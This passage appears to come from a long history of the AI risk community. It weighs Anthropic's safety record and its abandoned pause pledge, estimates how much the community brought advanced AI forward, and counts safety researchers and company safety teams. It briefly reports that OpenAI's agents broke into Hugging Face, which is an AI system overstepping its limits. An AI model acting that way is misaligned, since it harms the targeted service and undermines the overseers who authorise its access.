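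Other companies did publish similar frameworks, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Some also copied the filters that Anthropic uses to block questions about biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes, along with laws in California, New York and the European Union that make developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, agrees that such frameworks were a foundation for those laws.

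Anthropic probably deserves part of the credit, since it published its policy first. But Paul Christiano had been refining the idea and promoting it to other companies, and the British government asked the leading companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, another company might have gone first a few months later.

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies offer a rough test of whether Anthropic's example has spread. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. It led in five of the six categories, and OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had dropped from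 fourth to seventh. If all the companies were racing to the top, the worst of them should be catching up, and several are not. But the ranking supports Anthropic's more modest claim that it takes more care than its rivals.

The index also records a race to drop standards, because one company's decision to abandon a standard can spread just as a new standard can. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and sought work with armed forces. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said of the old bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed," in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

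Governments can also require every company to meet a safety standard, so that none is at a disadvantage for adopting it first. Anthropic's record on such requirements is mixed. In 2024 it lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed. It objected above all to the state enforcing safety rules before any harm had occurred. The bill applied only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times as many as Anthropic planned in 2023 to use for its next model. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the next year it supported a lighter law, SB 53.

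In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's recent essay on pacing the frontier, were too new to have become legal text. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates a bill with everything they want in it, but he thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a template as late as September. He concluded that the company would be roughly content with a compromise he considered unacceptable.

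### The end of the pause commitment

The strictest part of Anthropic's 2023 policy was a promise to pause development if the company could not put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next level. According to PC Gamer, the original wording was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, giving three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, and the slower laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time they ended. Second, governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, no single company could achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation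 RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades itself on them. It also publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. According to Anthropic, it revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

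Anthropic's defence has some merit. If it had kept the rule, it might have had to stop because the security the rule required did not exist, while companies with worse records carried on. Anthropic would then have lost most of its influence, and AI would have slowed only a little.

A promise to pause mattered mainly because it would bind the company even when its competitors went ahead. The founders had justified adding another competitor partly by saying that a careful company would set standards under pressure. When the pressure came, Anthropic abandoned its best-known standard and gave its rivals' behaviour as one reason. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any AI company's voluntary commitments. If that view spreads, it will be harder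 for the next company to gain anything by making such a promise.

### The case that Anthropic made things worse

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported a research programme called AI Safety Camp, made the fullest case against Anthropic in September 2025. He calls its founders "moderate accelerationists". He argues that they shortened the time to advanced AI, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a rival that competed on capability, and that nothing else they did could make up for this.

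Ellen thinks the same thing has happened three times. Founders voice their fears about AI, which brings them money and committed researchers from the AI risk community. The company then needs more computing power than those donors can pay for and comes to depend on a technology giant, as DeepMind did on Google, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon. Its leaders push the safety researchers aside. The community eventually stops trusting those leaders and trusts the next set of founders instead. Ellen accepts that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI has, but he still considers Anthropic reckless.

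He also doubts that anyone can hold the company to its purpose. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were to choose a majority of the company's directors with the public's long-term interest in mind. By the time he wrote, the trustees had chosen two technology executives, including Reed Hastings of Netflix, and Anthropic had praised both for their experience in growing companies.

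Ellen says his essay is not balanced. He gives Anthropic's safety research almost no weight because he thinks nobody will be able to control AGI well enough for it to stay safe. If he is right, every company that speeds up AI does harm that no research or industry standard can make up for. People who think the research might succeed have to give it some weight, and may reach a different conclusion. But events since he wrote have strengthened his account of the recurring pattern, which doesn't depend on his view that AGI can't be kept safe.

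On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also say it has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it.

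More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Soares signed for MIRI. Tegmark, Gary Marcus and Émile Torres also signed, though the four disagree about almost everything else in the history of AI risk. Other signatories included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to arrive as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) that the signatories all recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

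Some signatories run or have invested in firms that compete with Anthropic. The statement also concerns Anthropic's honesty and power, and it contains no estimate of how much slower the race would be without the company. Tegmark's signature is consistent with his own institute's index, since a C+ can be the highest grade given and still be a poor one.

### The case that Anthropic was worth founding

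An early Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, answered Ellen's essay on LessWrong. The employee still thought the company was an extraordinarily good way to make AI go well. The employee also thought that many of the essay's claims were wrong, that Hao and Tegmark were unreliable sources on Anthropic, and that commercial success could be part of a good strategy for safety. Before joining, the employee had written down what would make them resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the trust without a good replacement.

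The rebuttal is short and rests partly on information the employee can't share. Someone who set conditions in advance is more credible than someone who didn't, but these conditions are easy to satisfy. After February 2026, another reader asked what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy first.

A different defender argued that critics greatly overvalue delay. In this defender's view, if people who worry about AI refuse to work on frontier models, the main effect is that the models get built by people who worry less, and any delay is a smaller side effect. Suppose a tenth of the researchers able to build such models fear a catastrophe, and all of them stay away. Progress slows by perhaps a tenth, and nobody is left inside the companies to object to a reckless release. The weakness of this argument is that the worried researchers included several of the people who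 had scaled up GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they were not an average tenth.

Carlsmith makes the most careful case of the three, though he is more pessimistic about AI than many of Anthropic's critics. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic could be the company that does it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies build superintelligence yet.

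He joined because other companies will keep trying. A frontier company can do useful things that an outside institute cannot, such as publishing alignment research on the strongest models, demonstrating alarming behaviour in them, and arguing for regulation with the authority of someone who builds the technology. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh the pressure it adds to the race. He feels worse about the current AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison is hard to make fairly, because Anthropic's employees would be doing something else, perhaps at other companies or in government. He could also hardly do his job, helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave, elsewhere.

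Carlsmith warned against counting on Anthropic to do anything that would badly damage its business. He wrote this a few months before the company gave up its promise to pause and a year before it sold shares to the public. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and spend its efforts on public warnings and safety research that others could use.

One reader asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Another answered that by late 2024 the trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not dismiss him on their own. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust and then dismiss him.

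## How much earlier advanced AI came

Anthropic's critics say it shortened the time left before advanced AI, and its defenders say other companies would have kept going without it. Both can be partly right, and they disagree about how much acceleration Anthropic caused. Acceleration means how much earlier a level of AI capability arrives because of some action. If the early AI risk community brought AI forward by two weeks, that hardly matters, but ten years would be very hard to make up for.

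Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the community, but the question can be split into easier ones. For each way the community advanced AI, one can ask who would have done the same thing next, and how much later. The estimate has to exclude the part of the delay that a later starter would have made up because chips were cheaper by then. The total speedup also has to be consistent with the available chips and money.

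Most of the acceleration, if there was much, came from OpenAI's work on language models between 2018 and 2022.

### The scaling push at OpenAI

In 2018 OpenAI trained GPT-1, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. Few people outside the company noticed. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work, and neither was a safety researcher at the time.

Dario Amodei's safety team took an interest in Alec Radford's work on language models because it wanted to teach a system that could discuss human values. The team had been teaching a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people to choose between clips of its attempts. Geoffrey Irving told Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, that the team struggled for a while to make language models obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Radford gathered a larger and more varied collection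 of text, and Amodei's researchers trained bigger and bigger models on it, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and came out in 2019.

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. According to Karen Hao's history of the company, Microsoft's leaders wanted to invest, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. He wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them, and didn't care about video games or robots. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers showed him a larger version of GPT-2. They won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

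Microsoft was also about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Most researchers then considered a few dozen chips a lot, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 to train a single model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him. The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

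The safety researchers did not all support aggressive scaling. Mallaby lists Paul Christiano among those who favoured it, but Christiano told Richard Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, Irving supported the strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company. Amodei seems to have had a second motive for scaling, which was to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

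In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Using these laws, a company could train a few small models and predict fairly well how a much larger one would perform, so spending a hundred times more was less risky. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

Ngo has withdrawn his accusation that Amodei would not hold the paper back. One reader had pointed out that OpenAI kept the results private for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing them. The paper still helped other companies, but about six months later than it could have.

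### Who would have scaled up next

Google was the obvious candidate. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and it had far more chips and money than OpenAI. It had also built large language models but mostly kept them private.

| Announced | Company | Model | Parameters | Could the public use it before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Yes |
| January 2020 | Google | Meena, a chatbot | 2.6 billion | No |
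| Mid-2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Yes, through paid access |
| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA, a chatbot | 137 billion | Only small test groups |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | No |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion | No |

These dates put Google about a year behind OpenAI, but the later models were partly a response to GPT-3. Without GPT-3, Google would probably have taken longer than a year, although it was already building bigger chatbots, such as Meena. According to Hao, GPT-3 shocked researchers at Google, and Jeff Dean, who led research there, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. The company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Facebook also asked for the chips to build large language models after GPT-3, but their leaders weren't interested.

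A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months. GPT-3 was ten times larger than its predecessors, so OpenAI may have been about a year and a half ahead of the trend. (The number of parameters is only a rough guide to computing power, so this could be wrong by many months.)

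*Book review* says DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling. Ngo, who worked there, recalls that the few people who thought seriously about AGI expected it to need a body of some kind, if only a simulated one. Shane Legg had started a secretive team that trained virtual characters to act in simulated worlds. One of these worlds, called Gaia, was meant to help the characters develop intelligence somewhat as animals had, partly by hunting and eating one another. In 2019 the safety researcher Jan Leike argued in a talk at DeepMind that AGI might be only about six years away. His argument was based on the idea that existing methods would mostly need more computing power, and Ngo thinks almost nobody there except Legg was sympathetic to it.

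Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he could not say so. Hassabis thought language had limited value because words are not connected to the physical world. Irving circulated an argument he had written at OpenAI that text contains knowledge of the world because the people who wrote it were connected to the world. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance".

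GPT-3 came out in 2020, the year Irving helped to start Gopher, and Hao says it led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. DeepMind would probably have done so without Irving, but some months later. Irving's chatbot, Sparrow, surprised Hassabis, who had expected training on human feedback to be too simple to work. Work on Sparrow later contributed to Gemini, Google's main family of models.

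### Comparing one laboratory with another

Three companies had something like ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic trained Claude in the spring, DeepMind described Sparrow in September, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. A defender of OpenAI could argue that it brought such chatbots forward by a few months at most, since two rivals had already built similar systems.

This comparison is misleading because both rivals depended on the same community. Irving led the work on Sparrow, and several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, so without that community their chatbots would not have existed either.

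A fairer comparison is with people the community did not influence, such as the Google researchers who built Meena. Two of them left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So a public chatbot was coming without any help from safety researchers. But Character.AI's chatbots were mostly for entertainment and did not start a race, and its founders had also seen what GPT-3 could do.

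In early 2023, Christiano said he thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have trained a chatbot on human feedback or found something equally good regardless of what safety researchers did. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and asked for an example of a team that had no connection to Christiano or his arguments.

### ChatGPT and the money that followed

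ChatGPT changed what investors and rivals believed much more than it changed the technology. Mallaby concludes that after consumers embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Chinese companies had treated large language models as one research project among many. According to Hao, they and their investors began to fund very large models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT showed that such models could earn money.

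Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's launch in the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, including large technology companies' internal spending, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that new products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the most successful new product, so he found it reasonable to credit it with $10 billion.

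Christiano objected to the $10 billion figure as an estimate of money for OpenAI alone, but would accept it as a 2 to 5 percent increase in all AI investment. He thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and put the whole effect of ChatGPT's launch at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He believed the new money would go to projects aimed more directly at AGI, and counted each dollar of it as three to five times as important as an ordinary dollar of AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

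Christiano's estimate was lower mainly because he thought the public was bound to notice what language models could do. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT and would have shown them even if ChatGPT had not. He also warned that people tend to credit each of many events with a huge effect, so that the effects add up to far more than what actually changed. Credit for the one boom has to be divided among OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and the transformer.

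Both men underestimated the boom. Another participant doubted that each of the big technology companies could spend even $50 billion on AI that year, but by 2026 investors were putting more than $650 billion a year into AI infrastructure. This doesn't show that the launch mattered more than they thought, because GPT-4 might have attracted the same investment. Their estimates also took OpenAI and its models as given, so they cover the effect of releasing the chatbot but don't cover how much later it would have arrived if nobody had founded OpenAI.

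In a separate argument in 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months, mostly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. An opponent replied that releasing a product three months early does not bring AGI three months closer. The leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, so most of their research would have continued in the meantime. The critic thought the effect would grow over time, since earlier products attract money and staff sooner. But those products would have appeared eventually, and it isn't clear how releasing each one three months earlier could bring AGI forward by more than three months.

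### Overhang

The main argument that early acceleration does little harm is that it reduces overhang, the unused potential that allows a later jump in capabilities. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* describes a scenario in which the transformer paper appears in 2032, when the chips of the 2030s are already available, and GPT-8 arrives by 2035. In reality, six years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-4. On this argument, OpenAI made later progress slower and easier to follow by using up easy gains early.

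Part of this is certainly true. If computing power halves in price every two years, a company that starts two years late can buy twice as much for the same money. The computing power used by leading models has been growing about 4.5-fold each year, so it doubles every five and a half months. Cheaper computing alone would therefore let the late company make up five and a half of the 24 months, or about 23 percent.

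A late starter could make up more ground by increasing its spending faster. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), when ChatGPT appeared, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to making AI chips. The internet held huge amounts of text, and most office work had moved onto computers. The article reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. It also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would make the increase less than 200-fold, but either figure shows how quickly a late starter could have expanded.

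Ngo's objection that people who used this argument kept finding another input to speed up applies beyond algorithms and investment. Some tried to get American visas for more AI researchers. Others now want to start a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. Situational Awareness, an investment firm whose research director once worked for MIRI, invested $400 million to relieve a shortage in chip production. If safety-minded people relieve every shortage in turn, a pattern Ngo calls the "bottleneck of the gaps", none remains to slow AI down.

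Ngo adds that several people who take overhang seriously, including Christiano, also think AI may soon improve its own software so quickly that it hardly needs more chips. If so, the supply of chips will not ultimately slow AI down, and earlier progress just makes this rapid improvement start sooner.

A reader answered that everyone had agreed AGI would come sooner. The reader said the overhang argument was that AGI would then improve more slowly because it would have fewer chips to run on, even if AI were rewriting its own software. Another reader thought the timing had turned out almost as badly as possible, since AI seems likely to start improving itself just when spending on chips is rising fastest.

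The second reader is more convincing on present evidence, because the early push increased the supply of chips as well as using it. The first reader accepted that this could undermine the argument, but thought the details depended on timing and had not worked them out.

Overhang is still a good reason to believe that a slower world would have partly caught up, but how far depends on when advanced AI arrives. Second Thoughts reports a common expectation that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, after which it can't keep expanding at the present rate. A world that had started two years later would then close some of the gap while the faster world waited for new factories. If advanced AI arrives before 2030, the slower world would have little time to catch up.

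### A worked estimate

The table estimates how many months later each step would have come if nobody from the community had taken part. The middle column is a best guess, and the other two are the shortest and longest delays that seem reasonable.

| Push | Who else would have done it | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding | Google, Facebook and universities | 0 | 2 | 6 |
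| GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws | Google | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| ChatGPT's launch | Google or a startup | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Competition from Anthropic | Google, Meta and others | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total delay | | 6 | 21 | 48 |
| Share made up later | | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Acceleration | | 1.5 | 12 | 37 |

DeepMind gets a small number because its researchers would mostly have done similar work elsewhere. The second row includes its part in provoking Musk to start OpenAI, to avoid counting that twice. That row also covers DeepMind's turn to language models, because without OpenAI, Irving could not have brought OpenAI's ideas to DeepMind. The third row covers only the extra time between having a good enough model and releasing it to the public as a chatbot. Google had been slow to do this, perhaps to protect its profitable search engine.

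In the low estimate, a late starter makes up three quarters of the delay, mostly by spending faster. In the high estimate, it catches up only because chips get cheaper. In the middle estimate, a 21-month delay shrinks to about 12 months, so AI reached its present level about a year earlier than it otherwise would have. The extremes are unlikely because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. A range of six months to two years is more reasonable.

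These estimates are guesses. The second row matters most and depends almost entirely on Google. If Google's leaders would have ignored language models for four years instead of 15 months, the middle estimate rises from 12 months to 30. One of Anthropic's critics makes roughly this assumption and thinks OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes an imagined world without Yudkowsky's influence, where the public discovers language models in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years later than it actually did. That delay is within the table's range.

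Other people have estimated the effect of the whole community, mostly by intuition. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant thought AI had come about five years early. Another had believed that people usually estimated 10 to 40 years. A third put the chance of more than a decade at only about 3 percent, since cheap hardware would have tempted someone to try the same methods by then. A fourth argued that even if the community had put AI research ten years ahead, AGI would arrive less than four years early, because researchers who started later would have much better chips. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a reader estimated that safety researchers' work on capability could have changed the date by at most two to four years.

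The price of computing makes the largest of these estimates hard to believe. If that price halves every two years, it falls to a tenth in less than seven, so a team with a tenth of OpenAI's budget could have trained GPT-3 by early 2027. A delay of ten years or more would require that nobody with even that much money was curious enough to try, even though Google had already built Meena before GPT-3. A five-year delay is possible, but only if Google would have stayed cautious for most of that time and then failed to catch up.

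The community also held some things back. OpenAI delayed releasing the scaling laws for six months, and Anthropic kept the first Claude private. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning first. Ngo believes Janus did not publicise this widely for fear of speeding up AI. Someone else urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to keep quiet about the same technique, but now doubts that it made any difference and might not do it again.

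## What the field gained in researchers, safety teams and government concern

The early AI risk community may have made advanced AI arrive about a year sooner, but it also started a field of safety research that hardly existed before. The case made by the community's defenders depends on how big that field became and how much of it would have appeared anyway once chatbots began to frighten people.

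### Counting the people and the money

The newest full count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong. It lists the organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI and makes "an intuitive guess" at how many full-time staff each one had, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses add up to about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had counted 300 and 100, respectively.

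Funding is harder to track. Farquhar's totals stop at 2016. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a reference wiki, repeats an estimate that charitable donors gave between $110 million and $130 million in 2024. That is 17 to 20 times what the whole field, including companies, spent in 2016.

| Year | People working on AI safety | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30, from one participant's memory | $3.28m |
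| 2016 | No good count | $6.56m |
| 2022 | About 400 | No good figure |
| 2024 | No count | $110m–130m, charitable donors only |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | More than $150m from one team at Coefficient Giving |

The headcount's first estimate for 2015 was about 50 people. It assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so it used DeepMind's 2025 total of 30 safety researchers for every year from 2010. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered 30 people at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

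The recent figures are probably too low. Another reader noticed that each new version of the count includes people the previous one missed, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be one and a half times or twice the estimate. Someone commented on a second copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that dozens of organisations were missing. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, another page of the same wiki, 80,000 Hours gets "several thousand people" by including researchers at the big companies and universities.

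Counts of safety researchers depend heavily on who is included. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, puts the number at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI. Six months earlier, the LessWrong count had found only 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people working on governance at OpenAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 more in that time, so Olson presumably included people who stop today's products from misbehaving, whom the LessWrong author mostly left out.

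Nobody has a good figure for the whole AI workforce either, because existing measures lump together jobs that need very different skills, as CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* points out. One rough guess in 2023 was that 100,000 people worldwide did machine learning research, over 300 for each person working on alignment.

The gap may be widening. A reader of the LessWrong count thought the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety researchers. At 35 percent, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher would double in a little over six years. By headcount, then, the field has not achieved differential progress, though the ratio would probably be worse without the early community. The gap in money is even larger, since a year's investment in AI infrastructure is now over 4,000 times what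 Coefficient Giving's team gave away in 2025.

### Where the companies' safety teams came from

In June 2016 six researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that turned worries about misdirected goals into experiments that an ordinary machine learning researcher could run. One of its problems was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter. The six included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. This group and their friends started much of the later safety work inside companies.

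DeepMind's safety team has the longest unbroken history. Legg made his first hire in about 2013, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, joined later. Rohin Shah, who now helps lead the team, trained at the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell opened with money from Open Philanthropy. The LessWrong count put the team at 30 people in 2025, but a reader thought it had more than 40.

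OpenAI's first safety team left in stages. Amodei and several colleagues went to Anthropic, and Christiano founded a nonprofit. Leike then moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and rebuilt its safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far.

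The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, a change it had begun weeks earlier. But the company apparently broke its promise of computing power. According to Fortune (2024), people familiar with the team said it never got the 20 percent it was promised. Five sources backed Leike's complaint about computing power and said the shortage got worse after the board tried to remove Altman.

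That August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the dangers of AGI had left. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic. Moves like these don't shrink the field, since the researchers go on doing similar work, but they leave OpenAI with fewer people worried about these dangers and strengthen one of its rivals.

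OpenAI has since closed two more groups. In early 2026 it broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, which was supposed to promote the company's stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone, and gave the team's leader the title "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). In August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, notes that this came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and while the company was preparing to sell shares.

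### The three dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Without giving details, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had hired to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing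 anything. He believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. The company had reason to worry about secrets. That same month the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer denies it. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues could become less open about safety, as the three researchers fear, because nobody there knows exactly what the three did wrong.

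The careers of Korbak and Balesni show how far the early community's influence had spread. In 2025 they led a paper urging companies to keep models' reasoning readable. At the time, Korbak worked at the British government's AI institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, whose founder had read *Superintelligence* as a student. The field had produced people who could do this work inside OpenAI, the company with the most widely used chatbot, but it had no way to keep them there.

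Anthropic has not closed its safety teams, and the LessWrong count gave it 40 technical safety researchers in 2025, the most of any company.

People disagree about how much of these teams' work, such as training on human feedback, capability evaluations and interpretability, came from concern about AI risk, because a company that sells AI also wants it to be obedient and predictable.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

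Until 2023, very few leading AI scientists warned publicly that their work might cause a catastrophe. Two of the most important, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, changed their minds that spring. Hinton was one of the three creators of AlexNet, and he, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton and Bengio had both come across the early community's arguments long before.

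In 2015 a New Yorker writer watched Hinton discuss AI with Nick Bostrom at a meeting in England. Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use powerful machines, but he did not expect them before 2070. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so.

He gave two reasons in interviews that spring, neither of which came from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Recent models could do things he had not expected so soon, such as explaining why a joke was funny. He had also been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and had concluded that ordinary digital ones had an advantage. A thousand copies of one model can each read something different and then immediately share everything they learned, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

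Bengio had been even closer to the subject. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, and he had read Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He has written that he knew the arguments but did not take them to heart until he used ChatGPT. He had thought human-level AI was decades away, or perhaps much further, but now guessed it would take between five and 20 years.

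Working models convinced Hinton and Bengio after arguments alone had not. This supports the view that ChatGPT did more than the community to create expert concern. But the literature Bengio then began reading already existed, and organisations were ready to make use of his name and Hinton's.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause, and Bengio signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, which had opened the year before with money from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had resigned four weeks earlier, signed it along with Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Without the two organisations, Hinton and Bengio would presumably have given the same interviews, but a joint warning would have taken longer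 to arrange and might have been vaguer.

### The British summit and institute

The British government acted fastest. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and two weeks later announced a summit. On 1 and 2 November, ministers from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, with £100 million in funding, to test new models.

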